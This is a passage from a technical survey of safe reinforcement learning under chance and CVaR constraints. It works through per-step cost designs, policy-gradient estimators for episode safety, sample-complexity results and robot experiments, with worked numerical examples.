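An industrial test by Geibel and Wysotzki shows how to avoid both distortions. They controlled the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column. The reward at each step was minus the squared deviation of the outflow from its target, and the tank's level and concentrations had to stay within permitted ranges throughout the run with a given probability. Their simulation stopped at the first violation and assigned the failed state a value of zero. A controller could have achieved the same zero return by holding the outflow at its target from then on, since further violations would not have affected the chance constraint. In other tasks, the best return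 still available after a failure is usually unknown. With a flag, the episode continues after the failure, so this return does not have to be estimated.

If the episode continues after the first violation, however, later violations add no penalty. This is why the planner described earlier kept travelling through the restricted area once it had entered. If the episode ends at that point, the agent collects no data on what happens after a violation and cannot learn to recover. A real robot that brushes against a shelf will probably keep moving, in states its policy was never trained on. Ending the episode is better suited to failures that also end the run in practice, such as a helicopter crash.

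A single penalty per episode also gives little information for learning, because it is the same for a brief violation and a long one. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) therefore train on the number of violations in an episode, which they describe as a finer signal than a binary one. For verification, they instead count an episode as safe only if it has no violations. They compute a Bayesian probability that the policy meets its limit, starting from a uniform prior over failure rates. With this prior, 58 test episodes without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,994 such episodes for the same confidence.

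Another difficulty is that the agent has to fail before it can learn the penalty for failure. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) criticizes Geibel and Wysotzki's method because it has to visit error states, such as car collisions and helicopter crashes, repeatedly to estimate the risk. This is acceptable in a simulator but rarely on real hardware.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) addresses this by applying the penalty before the failure. The method requires a backup policy that is safe from the usual starting states. When the agent proposes an action whose estimated failure probability exceeds that of the backup by more than a set threshold, the backup takes over. In the agent's training data, the episode ends there with a reward of −1. The agent always has an action that would not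 trigger the backup, so the best policy under these modified rewards never triggers it and can later run without it. In simulated robot tasks, the method produced only a small fraction as many unsafe training episodes as standard safe learning algorithms.

The intervention can also keep the agent away from high-reward behaviour. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Wagener and colleagues show that the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the best policy would have triggered the backup, plus the learner's error. At γ = 0.99, if that probability is 10%, the loss could reach 20 out of a maximum return of 100, before adding the learner's error.

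### What a discounted charge limits

Many learning algorithms discount the single charge along with the rewards. A first violation at step t then costs γ^t instead of 1. Imagine that someone watches the agent and, after each step, stops watching with probability 1 − γ. The probability that this observer is still watching at step t is also γ^t. It follows that

E[ Σ_t γ^t f_t ] = P( the first violation occurs while the observer is still watching ).

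Wagener and colleagues prove this equivalence in a slightly different form. They average the probability of remaining safe up to step h over all h, weighting each h by (1 − γ)γ^h, the probability that the observer's last step is h. A limit of δ on the discounted cost is thus an exact chance constraint over a period of random, geometrically distributed length. At γ = 0.99, this period lasts 100 steps on average.

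Late failures can therefore go largely unpunished. Suppose a policy fails at step 200 in 30% of its episodes and never fails otherwise. With γ = 0.99, its expected discounted charge is 0.3 × 0.99^200 = 0.3 × 0.134, or about 0.04. The policy satisfies a limit of 0.05, although its true failure probability is six times that limit. A policy that failed in every episode would also pass if it never failed before step 299.

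Whether this matters depends on what γ represents. The discounted constraint correctly describes the working life of a machine that has a 1% chance of being retired at each step for reasons unrelated to safety, but not a mission with a fixed length of 300 steps.

Leaving the cost undiscounted while discounting the reward restores the exact constraint but makes learning harder. The penalised objective becomes

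E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ] − λ E[ Σ_t f_t ] = E[ Σ_t γ^t (r_t − λγ^(−t) f_t) ],

so the penalty grows over the episode relative to the reward at the same step. At γ = 0.99, it is about 7.5 times its initial size by step 200. The best action in a given state can then depend on the time, as *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* notes, and a policy that receives only the state can't reproduce this.

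Geibel and Wysotzki warn that their algorithm may oscillate in this case. They suggest learning with the discounted risk while keeping a separate undiscounted estimate to decide when ξ has become too large. For the policy that fails at step 200, that estimate would be 0.30, and the search would stop. On their grid, both versions of the algorithm found the same policy.

Mestres and colleagues limit the discounted count of unsafe steps to δγ^T. This stricter limit also restores the guarantee when an episode is charged only once. For an episode that ends at step 200, the limit is 0.0067, so the policy above no longer satisfies it.

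### Charging the step at which the total passes the limit

The same idea works when harm accumulates and the requirement is P(C > d) ≤ δ. Let k_t be the cost accumulated before step t, so that k_0 = 0 and k_(T+1) = C. Let I_t be 1 if k_t exceeds d and 0 otherwise. With a limit d of zero or more, I_0 is 0, and the final indicator is the sum of its changes from one step to the next:

I_(T+1) = (I_1 − I_0) + (I_2 − I_1) + … + (I_(T+1) − I_T).

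All the intermediate terms cancel. Each difference depends on what happens during one step, so it can serve as a per-step cost. If costs are never negative, the indicator can change only once, from 0 to 1. The charge is then 1 at the step where

k_t ≤ d < k_t + c_t

and 0 at every other step, and its expected sum is exactly P(C > d). For example, with d = 5 and four costs of 2, the running totals are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The third step incurs the charge, and the fourth incurs nothing.

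Costs can be negative, for example when an electric car recovers energy going downhill. With a limit of 5 and costs of 4, 3 and −3, the running totals are 4, 7 and 4. The second step adds a penalty of 1, and the third must subtract it because the final total is within the limit. With discounting, the two no longer cancel exactly. At γ = 0.99, the penalty has a weight of 0.99 and the subtraction 0.9801, so an episode that met the limit still has a net penalty of 0.0099.

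Without the refund, the expected charge is the probability that the running total ever exceeds d. This may be the better requirement for a battery, since a car that runs empty before the descent never gets to recharge. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) credits McMahan and Zhu (2024) with planning and learning algorithms for the strictest version, in which the total must stay within the limit at every step with probability one.

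The crossing charge depends on k_t, so the state must again include the running cost or the remaining budget. Chow and colleagues use such an enlarged state for both their chance and CVaR constraints. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) tracks the remaining budget instead of the episode's full history, which reduces computation, although the computation still grows with the size of the enlarged state space. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) estimates in advance whether a given budget is enough to finish safely from each state, and excludes actions that would leave too little budget.

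### Policies that cannot see the budget

A policy can ignore the budget even if the critic uses it, but this may make it less safe. Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two steps. Restated with non-negative costs and a limit of d = 2, the first step costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. At the second step, the agent chooses between a steady action that costs 1 and a gamble that costs 0 or 3 with equal probability. The probability of exceeding the limit depends on what the first step has left of the budget:

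| Budget before the second step | Steady action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A policy that doesn't observe the budget has to treat both rows alike. It exceeds the limit in half of all episodes whether it always chooses the steady action, always gambles or mixes the two at random. Observing the budget lets the policy take the steady action in the first row and gamble in the second, which halves the violation probability to 0.25. Xu and Mannor also prove that the state, the time and the running total are enough for an optimal policy.

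The example also shows how a chance constraint can encourage risk-taking. With no budget left, the steady action is certain to break the limit, so only the gamble can stay within it, even though its average cost is higher (1.5 against 1). Once the total has passed the limit, further costs don't change whether the episode counts as a violation. Where those costs still do harm, the crossing charge needs a supplement, such as a fixed penalty for each step after the budget is spent.

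### Why exact planning is hard

A good policy is still hard to find when the agent can see the budget. Xu and Mannor prove that the planning problem is NP-hard even when all the transition probabilities are known. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of its description, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

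The proof starts from the knapsack problem, which asks whether some selection of items has a total weight of at most W and a total value of at least V. Xu and Mannor turn each item into one step of an episode, where the agent either takes the item or skips it. Taking an item of value v and weight w earns a reward of v, but the agent continues safely only with probability 2^(−w) and otherwise suffers a ruinous loss. An agent that takes items with a total weight of 10 therefore survives with probability 2^(−10). So a policy that earns at least V with probability at least 2^(−W) exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. The translation is efficient only if it stores the probabilities as exponents. Deciding whether any policy meets the constraint in a chance-constrained problem is therefore at least as hard as the knapsack problem.

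The number of possible running totals makes this difficult. If the reward at each step is a whole number between −K and K, Xu and Mannor's algorithm creates about 2TK copies of each state, one for each total, and gives a reward of 1 at the end of every episode that reaches the target. Ordinary planning on the enlarged problem then finds the policy most likely to succeed. With 100 steps and K = 10, each state has about 2,000 copies. Counting in cents instead of euros multiplies K by 100 and raises the number to 200,000. A limit on non-negative costs needs fewer copies, since one copy can cover every total above the limit. For whole-number costs and a limit of d = 5, seven copies are enough, one for each total from 0 to 5 and one for all totals above 5.

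The same enlarged state works for maximising expected reward under the chance constraint. Adding the final indicator as a second signal alongside the reward gives a CMDP that a linear program can solve. The best policy for this CMDP may have to randomise, which is never necessary when only maximising the probability of success. When rewards are not whole numbers, Xu and Mannor round them to a grid. The resulting policy is at least as likely to reach the target V as any other policy is to reach V + ε, and the running time grows polynomially with 1/ε.

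This hardness does not affect the joint chance constraint on unsafe states, because tracking that constraint requires only a binary flag, regardless of the episode's length or how finely cost is measured.

### Learning a table of violation probabilities

Lu and Yi compute a larger version of the two-step example's table, with an entry for every state, remaining budget and time. Their costs are discounted and at most 1 per step, and their episodes have no fixed end. To make the table finite, they stop after H steps, where H is large enough that all later costs together cannot exceed a small allowance, and subtract this allowance from the budget. They also round budgets and charges conservatively, which requires a fine grid. Suppose γ = 0.99, the limit is 5 and an agent has a cost of 0.02 at every step. Its discounted total is 2, which is within the limit. With budget units of 0.1, however,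 every charge rounds up to a full unit, and the budget runs out after about 50 steps. Lu and Yi's theorem uses units of at most (1 − γ)/128, or about 0.00008 here, so rounding adds at most about 0.11 to the total. But the table then has about 64,000 budget levels at each of about 1,400 time steps, or 90 million entries for every state.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Lu and Yi estimate them with a simulator that can draw next states for any state and action. They form a set of plausible distributions around each estimate and use the worst one in each update of the table. If the true distributions all lie within their sets, no entry understates the risk. This holds for all the policies in their class at once, including one chosen after seeing the data, so the planner doesn't need new samples for each candidate.

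Two quantities determine how many samples the method needs. The first, ε, is the acceptable shortfall in return. The second, ρ, is a safety margin: Lu and Yi compare the learned policy with the best policy whose violation probability in the rounded problem is at most δ − ρ. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the required number of samples is

|S||A| × ( 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term covers the estimation of the return, and the second covers the proof of safety. Halving the margin quadruples the second term, but this term is the larger one only if ρ is below (1 − γ)ε, which at γ = 0.99 is a hundredth of ε. The number of budget levels affects at most the logarithmic factors, because the transition probabilities are the same at every budget. Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no other method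 can need substantially fewer samples in the worst case. Their comparison hides the loss from rounding, however, since the benchmark policy also has to pass the rounded test.

Lu and Yi conclude that chance constraints need not require more data than ordinary constraints on expected cost, even though planning is harder. But Lu and Yi's theorem assumes a planner, which is a strong requirement for large problems given Xu and Mannor's result. The theorem also covers only deterministic policies and requires each action to have a small, bounded number of possible next states.

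The test used a simulated electricity network with 14 nodes and one battery. The total severity of line overloads could exceed a limit d in at most δ = 15% of episodes. A comparison method instead kept the expected total severity below δd, which guarantees the chance constraint by Markov's inequality. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the table-based method chose the best policy in all 60 trials, for a return of 4.464. The expected-cost method could not certify any policy with up to 10,000 samples. Even with exact knowledge of the network, its best return would have been 4.455. The exact constraint therefore improved the return by only 0.2% in this test, and its clearer advantage was that it needed less data.

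For problems where estimating all the transition probabilities is impractical, Lu and Yi propose an algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from sampled episodes, with the remaining budget as one of the policy's inputs. Training is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Safety depends on a final test with fresh episodes, and the algorithm returns no policy if the measured violation rate is too close to δ. With a single constraint, a margin of ρ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the test takes about 74,000 episodes. For δ = 0.05, the policy passes only if at most 4.5% of them exceed the limit.

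## Training directly on whether the episode was safe

The policy gradient works for any number computed from an episode, including 1 if the episode stayed safe and 0 if it did not. A learner can therefore train on the joint chance constraint directly, without per-step penalties, although the resulting gradient estimates are noisy.

### The gradient of a yes-or-no outcome

Let Z be 1 if every state in an episode is safe and 0 otherwise. The chance constraint is then E[Z] ≥ 1 − δ. If p_θ(τ) is the probability of a particular episode τ under a policy with parameters θ, then

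P(safe) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) Z(τ).

Only p_θ depends on θ, because the states in an episode determine Z. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, it follows that

∇P(safe) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) Z(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) = E[ Z · Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) ].

This is the general policy gradient given earlier, with Z in place of R. Averaging the last bracket over any number of sampled episodes gives an unbiased estimate, one that is correct on average. The learner doesn't need a model of the environment or a flag in the state.

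Chen, Subramanian and Paternain derived this formula in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and believed it was the first explicit gradient for such a constraint. Earlier methods had replaced the probability with a bound or approximated its gradient. Mestres and colleagues trace the underlying technique to work by Glynn in 1990.

The drawback is that every action in an episode gets the same weight, Z. The learner cannot leave out what happened before an action, as it can with a sum of rewards, because one early violation makes Z zero whatever the agent does later. The estimate is also zero for every unsafe episode, so the agent learns only from safe ones.

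Suppose an episode has two steps. At each step, the agent takes a risky action with probability 0.5 and a cautious one otherwise, and a risky action causes a violation with probability 0.2. The agent then stays safe in 81% of episodes. Let θ be the log-odds of the risky action, so that ∇log π is 0.5 for a risky action and −0.5 for a cautious one. An episode with two cautious actions is always safe and gives a gradient estimate of −1, which makes the policy more cautious. An episode with two risky actions and no violation gives +1, which makes the policy riskier. These two kinds of episode make up 25% and 16% of the total, and all others give 0, so the average is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09, which is the correct gradient. But a single estimate has a standard deviation of 0.63, about seven times the size of the gradient.

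### Giving each action its own credit

Chen and colleagues call this estimate SPG-REINFORCE, where SPG stands for safe policy gradient and REINFORCE is a classic policy-gradient algorithm. In 2023 they added a less noisy form, SPG-Actor-Critic. It splits Z at step t into two factors: whether the agent has been safe up to t, and whether it will be safe afterwards. The first factor is already known when the agent chooses a_t. A critic replaces the second with its expected value, Q_t(s_t, a_t), the probability of staying safe from step t+1 to the end. The gradient becomes

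∇P(safe) = E[ Σ_t Z_0:t · Q_t(s_t, a_t) · ∇log π(a_t|s_t) ],

where Z_0:t is 1 if all states up to step t are safe. Each action now has a weight that reflects its own prospects, and a failed episode still contributes through the steps before its first violation.

Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of the weights has lower variance in this form. But their theorem leaves out the factors ∇log π, so they call the lower variance of the gradient itself "merely an intuition". For any single step, replacing a random outcome with its expected value cannot raise the variance. The full gradient adds up many steps, though, and correlations between them could offset any reduction.

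Another way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline from each weight. Mestres and colleagues prove a general form of the gradient in which the baseline can depend on anything that happened before the action. Subtracting it leaves the average unchanged, because the expected value of ∇log π is zero at every step. In the two-step example, the baseline makes far more difference than the critic does alone:

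| Weight on each action | Variance of one estimate | Episodes for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.402 | about 5,000 |
| Z − 0.81 | 0.066 | about 800 |
| Z_0:t · Q_t, with an exact critic | 0.351 | about 4,300 |
| Z_0:t · (Q_t − average of Q_t over the policy's actions) | 0.0002 | 3 |

The last row uses a baseline and the exact Q_t. A learned critic has errors, which can bias the gradient when the critic replaces the outcome, as in the last two rows.

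### Results from 2022 and 2023

In the 2022 experiment, a simulated agent crossed a square field with five obstacles in 20 steps. With a fixed penalty of λ = 6, it learned a safe route in 40,000 episodes. Raising λ increased the share of safe episodes and lowered the reward. Across penalties from 0.5 to 14, the most difficult case took 2,000,000 episodes. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the zero estimates from unsafe episodes slowed learning.

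The 2023 experiments instead adjusted λ after each episode. With δ = 0.05 and a step size of 0.002, a safe episode lowers λ by 0.0001 and an unsafe one raises it by 0.0019, so λ stops drifting when one episode in 20 is unsafe. Over 250,000 episodes and five runs, both gradients brought average safety to about 0.95, and the actor-critic form did so faster and with less variation. The multiplier settled near 20 for SPG-REINFORCE but near 10 for SPG-Actor-Critic. The two values should have agreed if both gradients were accurate and led to the same policy. The critic may have caused the difference, since it estimated future safety from only the distance to the nearest obstacle, using two learned parameters.

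The same paper makes the comparison described earlier, in which agents trained on Z generally had higher returns than equally safe agents trained on the expected number of unsafe steps. In the 20-step task, the penalty ranged from 10 to 50 per failed episode for agents trained on Z, and from about 2 to 12 per unsafe step for the others.

Chen and colleagues also trained a simulated lunar lander to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout each episode, with a target of 95% safe episodes. Averaged over ten runs, the results were:

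| Training signal | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 84.3% |
| Count of unsafe steps | 89.0% |
| SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3% |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3% |

The count-based agents had about the same return as the SPG-REINFORCE agents, while SPG-Actor-Critic came close to the return of the unconstrained agents. But this does not show that the count is a worse constraint. By Boole's inequality, any policy with an expected count of at most 0.05 is safe in at least 95% of episodes. The count-based agents were safe in only 89%, so either training failed to meet that limit or the limit was set above 0.05.

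The results on two Safety Gym navigation tasks need similar care. On a task with a simulated car, SPG-Actor-Critic had a return of 14.6 and a safety of 99.1%, compared with 7.9 and 89.4% for a count-based algorithm. The count-based algorithm's safety had a standard deviation of 29.8 percentage points over ten runs. Nine runs at about 99.3% and one at 0% would give almost exactly these figures, so a single failed run may explain the whole difference in safety. On the other task, which used a simpler robot, SPG-Actor-Critic had a safety of 94.3%, compared with 89.4% for the count-based algorithm, and their returns of 6.8 and 5.6 differed by much less than the spread of about 6.

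### Between the count and the episode outcome

The count of unsafe steps gives a less noisy signal, while Z matches the requirement exactly. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a family of constraints that contains both. Take every window of m consecutive states in an episode and call a window bad if it contains an unsafe state. The constraint is

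E[ number of bad windows ] ≤ δ.

With m = 1, the constraint is the limit on the expected count. With m = T+1, the only window is the whole episode, so the constraint is the joint chance constraint. For every m in between, the constraint is a safe approximation, because an unsafe episode has at least one bad window.

Chen and Paternain argue that longer windows bring the constraint closer to the original requirement but make the gradient noisier. The first part does not always hold. Consider an episode of 100 states with a ten-step violation in the middle:

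| Window length m | Bad windows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 11 | 20 |
| 50 | 51 |
| 91 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 |

A window of 50 states overstates the risk about five times as much as the plain count does. Here, only windows longer than 91 states are less conservative than the plain count.

Their training algorithm avoids this problem by adjusting λ according to whether the whole episode was safe. It still gives the agent a bonus of λ at each step if the last m states were all safe. Training doesn't use the limit on bad windows, so λ can fall once more than 1 − δ of episodes are safe. The window length only determines how long the agent goes without the bonus after a violation. The state has to include a counter of the steps since the last violation so that a critic can predict the bonus from it. In six simulated tasks with a ball or a car, Chen and Paternain report a better trade-off between return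 and safety than with either extreme.

### From average guarantees to the final policy

For the algorithm that adjusts λ after each episode, Chen and colleagues prove that the safety probability, averaged over all the policies produced in training, is at least 1 − δ in the long run. They also prove that the average return comes close to the best possible. Both results assume that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy for the current λ before each change in λ, but in the experiments it took only one gradient step. A bound on the average also doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets the safety constraint. With δ = 0.05, a run that alternated between a policy that never fails and one that fails in 10% of episodes would satisfy the bound, but it could end on the policy that fails.

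Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence for the final policy instead. Their algorithm subtracts (ω/2)λ² from the Lagrangian, for a small positive ω. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier λ is then the violation divided by ω, or zero if there is no violation. This keeps λ from oscillating but introduces a bias, because λ can be positive only while the policy slightly exceeds the limit. If a task needs a multiplier of 20 and ω is 0.001, the violation is 0.02, so a 5% limit becomes 7% in practice. A smaller ω or a tighter limit corrects this.

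The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the Lagrangian has a saddle point, which means penalised training can reach the best constrained return. The second is that its gradient is large wherever the policy is far from the best one for the current λ, so training cannot get stuck at a poor policy. Under these assumptions, Montenegro and colleagues show that the final policy converges to a globally optimal one that satisfies the constraints. The speed of convergence doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, so the result also covers continuous problems.

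These assumptions are harder to justify for Z than for a sum of costs. Montenegro and colleagues note that the gradient condition holds if the policy class satisfies it for every possible reward function, as some policy classes do in small problems. That argument relies on the penalised objective being a sum of per-step rewards, but Z is such a sum only if the state includes a flag for past violations. The saddle point may also not exist. Chen and colleagues prove only that the best penalised value exceeds the best constrained return by no more than their bound on the loss from using the count.

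Montenegro and colleagues also extend their algorithms from expected costs to several risk measures through a single formula with adjustable parameters. The constraints have a common structure, an expected function F of the total cost C that may include an auxiliary number η:

min over η of E[ F(C, η) ] ≤ limit.

| Constraint | F(C, η) | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 1 if C > d, otherwise 0 | δ |
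| CVaR | η + max(C − η, 0)/δ | d |
| Mean-variance, with weight w on the variance | C + w(C − η)² | d |

For the mean-variance constraint, the best η is the mean cost, which makes the expected value of (C − η)² equal to the variance. For a fixed η, the policy gradient is E[ F(C, η) · Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) ], the same formula as before with F in place of Z. The same learner can therefore handle all three constraints, but it has the same difficulty assigning credit to individual actions.

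One of their algorithms avoids that difficulty by drawing the policy's parameters at random once, at the start of an episode. The policy can then be deterministic, and the gradient contains one term for that draw instead of one for each action. The learner makes only one random choice per episode, so one outcome per episode is a natural signal, though the gradient estimate can still be noisy.

### Limiting violations during training

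The methods so far can break the constraint many times before λ reaches the right level. Mestres and colleagues use an update rule without a multiplier, designed to keep every intermediate policy close to safe. Let G(θ) be the constraint value, for example the failure probability minus δ, so that a policy satisfies the constraint when G ≤ 0. At each update, the algorithm finds the direction v closest to the reward gradient ∇J that satisfies

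αG(θ) + ∇G(θ)·v + (β/2)|v|² ≤ 0,

and changes the parameters from θ to θ + hv. The positive numbers α, β and h are settings. If the policy is safe with some slack, the condition lets an update use up at most a fraction αh of the slack, to first order. If the policy is unsafe, the update has to remove at least that fraction of the violation. With αh = 0.1, for example, a violation of 0.05 has to fall to 0.045 or less. The term with β leaves room for curvature, which a first-order estimate misses. If no direction satisfies the condition, the algorithm ignores the reward and moves to reduce G.

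With exact values of G and its gradient and small enough steps, a policy that starts safe remains safe throughout training. In practice the algorithm has to estimate both from sampled episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that after k updates, with high probability,

G(θ_k) ≤ (1 − αh)^k G(θ_0) + (1 − (1 − αh)^k) c, where

c = b₀ + ε + (√n·b₁ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh)).

Here b₀ is the bias in the estimate of G, b₁ is the largest bias in any component of its gradient, and ε is the sampling error. The policy has n parameters, and L limits how fast the gradient of G can change. An initial violation fades to at most c, which depends on the bias and the sampling error. More episodes per update reduce ε but not the bias. A designer who knew c could compensate by tightening the constraint by c.

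The number of episodes needed grows with 1/ε². For a constraint based on Z, estimating G to within 0.01 would take about 300,000 episodes per update, with a one-in-a-million chance of a larger error each time. Estimating the gradient would take far more.

They also prove that some of the policies produced in training approximately satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Such a policy may be only locally optimal, but the proof does not need the strong gradient condition of Montenegro and colleagues.

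### Tests on a humanoid robot and a drone

The theory covers the joint chance constraint directly, but none of the robot experiments used it. Mestres and colleagues found that training on Z "tends to stall learning", possibly because the signal is sparse. They instead used the smoothed per-step cost described earlier for all four tasks, three with a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and one with a small Crazyflie drone.

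| Task | Safety requirement | δ | Constraint used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, centre of pressure within the feet's support area | 0.1 | Per-step cost |
| G1 squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | 0.1 | Per-step cost |
| G1 crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | 0.1 | Per-step cost |
| Crazyflie flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena edge | 0.05 | Per-step cost |

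Training took place in simulation. The algorithm first computed an ordinary update with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update changes the policy. If this update satisfied the safety condition, the algorithm accepted it. Otherwise, it used the closest direction that satisfied it and shortened the step if the policy would change too much.

Mestres and colleagues measured safety as the share of episodes with at least one violation, which matches the original requirement. Over five runs per task, their method broke the humanoid constraints much less often than plain PPO and reached a similar reward in walking. In squatting, it was safer than constrained policy optimization and earned more reward. It was also safer than PPO with an adjustable multiplier and earned about the same reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as their method, but only with the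 right penalty for the task. In the drone task, plain PPO already had penalties for approaching obstacles and for collisions, but it still violated the constraint more often than their method, and raising the penalties made training unstable.

The policies then ran on the physical robots without further training. The humanoid performed the learned movements, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena. These runs were demonstrations and did not measure a failure rate.

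Mestres and colleagues acknowledge several gaps between their theory and these experiments. The number of episodes and the step sizes did not meet the conditions of the proofs. Learned critics, repeated PPO steps and leaving discount weights out of the policy gradient all introduced bias, and they have no tight bounds on it. In the crawling task, the height limit tightened from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during training, but the theory assumes a fixed constraint.

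The guarantees are loose at the settings used in the experiments. In the squatting task, α was 0.00002, h was 0.5, and training made about 6,000 updates. After those updates, the factor (1 − αh)^k is still 0.94, so the theorem guarantees the removal of only 6% of an initial violation. Even with no bias and ε = 0.01, c would be at least 2.5, while the constraint allows a discounted total of about 0.02 unsafe steps per episode. Discounting also weakens the constraint. With 500 steps and γ = 0.99, meeting it exactly would not bound the failure probability below 1. The evidence that these policies are safe therefore comes from the violation rates measured in simulation.

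## Charging the part of the cost that lies in the tail

The single charge and the yes-or-no outcome treat every failed episode alike, whereas conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) also depends on how far an episode exceeds the limit. CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction δ of episodes. Computing it from this definition requires sorting complete episodes by cost, which does not suit a learner that sums per-step values. Rockafellar and Uryasev found an equivalent formula that needs only an expectation, and a per-step charge follows from it.

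### CVaR as a minimum over thresholds

Let (x)+ be x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula is

CVaR_δ(C) = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)+] / δ }.

Here η is a threshold, and (C − η)+ is the part of an episode's cost that lies above it. A small increase in η raises the first term by the same amount. It lowers the second term by P(C > η)/δ times that amount, because it shrinks the excess in every episode that costs more than η. As η increases, the sum therefore falls while more than a fraction δ of episodes cost more than η and rises once fewer do, so the minimum is at the value-at-risk (VaR).

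Policy B's cost is 50 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise, so its VaR at δ = 0.05 is 0. At η = 0, the formula gives 0.04 × 50/0.05 = 40, which is the CVaR found earlier. At η = 10 it gives 10 + 0.04 × 40/0.05 = 42, and at η = −1 it gives 59.

Because CVaR is the minimum, every fixed η gives an upper bound on it. The table shows the bounds for the four warehouse policies:

| Policy | η = 0 | η = 2 | η = 4 | η = 5 | CVaR |
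|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 42 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 40 | 40.4 | 40.8 | 41 | 40 |
| C | 12 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 45 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

Even with a badly chosen threshold, the constraint therefore never accepts a bad policy, though it may reject a good one. With a limit of 5, the threshold η = 4 classifies all four policies correctly, while η = 0 and η = 2 reject all of them. At η = 0 the constraint becomes E[C] ≤ δd, the limit from Markov's inequality that Lu and Yi used for comparison. At η = d it allows only policies that practically never exceed d.

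The upper bound holds for the true expectation. An engineer who tries many thresholds on the same test episodes and keeps the lowest result will underestimate CVaR on average, because taking the minimum favors estimates that happen to be too low. Fixing the threshold η first and then running fresh test episodes avoids this bias.

### How the tail bounds the probability of a violation

CVaR ≤ d guarantees the chance constraint P(C > d) ≤ δ because CVaR is never below VaR. The formula gives a second proof, which also covers any fixed η. Take an η below d. In an episode that costs more than d, the ratio (C − η)+/(d − η) is above 1, and in every other episode it is at least 0. It is therefore never smaller than the indicator of a violation, and taking expectations gives

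P(C > d) ≤ E[(C − η)+] / (d − η).

Suppose a policy satisfies η + E[(C − η)+]/δ ≤ d. Rearranging gives E[(C − η)+] ≤ δ(d − η). If η is below d, Markov's inequality then implies that the violation probability is at most δ. If η equals d, the expected excess over d must be zero, so violations have probability zero. No policy can satisfy the constraint with η above d, because the excess is never negative.

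*Chance Constrained Optimization*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides, derives the same constraint in the opposite direction. It starts from the bound on the violation probability, treats the distance d − η as a free scale, and obtains CVaR by choosing the best scale.

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, construct a general class of convex replacements for chance constraints that may be intractable. Convexity makes the resulting problems efficient to solve, and every solution that satisfies a replacement also satisfies the original chance constraint.

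Among convex functions of the total cost, the ratio above gives the tightest bound. Any convex function that is never below the indicator is at least 1 at C = d and never falls below its tangent there. If the tangent slopes upward, its positive part, and therefore the function, is at least (C − η)+/(d − η), where η is the point at which a line with the same slope and a value of 1 at C = d reaches zero. Otherwise, the function is at least 1 everywhere and gives no useful bound.

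Convexity helps less in reinforcement learning. In a small problem with known transitions, the expected excess for a fixed η is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, provided the state includes the running cost. A linear program can then find the best policy for that η. But the expected excess is generally not a convex function of a neural network's weights, so training can settle on a suboptimal policy.

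A policy can satisfy the probabilistic constraint and still violate the CVaR constraint, as policy B does. Its violation probability is 4%, but the lowest bound the inequality gives is 40%, at η = 0. In general, if failed episodes each cost m times the limit, with m above 1, and all others cost nothing, CVaR ≤ d allows failures in at most a fraction δ/m of episodes. Policy B's failures cost ten times the limit, so the CVaR constraint would allow them in at most 0.5% of episodes, rather than the 5% that the probabilistic constraint allows.

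### A charge for each step's share of the excess

Let k_t again be the cost accumulated before step t. The excess over η grows during step t by

e_t = (k_t + c_t − η)+ − (k_t − η)+.

When these increases are added over the episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving (C − η)+ if η is at least 0. If costs are never negative, e_t is the part of the step's cost that is added after the running total reaches η. For example, with η = 4 and costs of 2, 3 and 4, the running totals are 2, 5 and 9. The first step stays below the threshold, the second goes 1 beyond it, and the third lies entirely above it, so the charges are 0, 1 and 4. Their sum is 9 − 4 = 5.

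With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the constrained problem becomes

J(π) − λ( η + E[(C − η)+]/δ − d ).

For a fixed η and λ, the terms λη and λd are the same for every policy, so the agent optimises the reward r_t − (λ/δ)e_t. At δ = 0.05, the penalty is 20λ for each unit of cost above the threshold and zero for cost below it.

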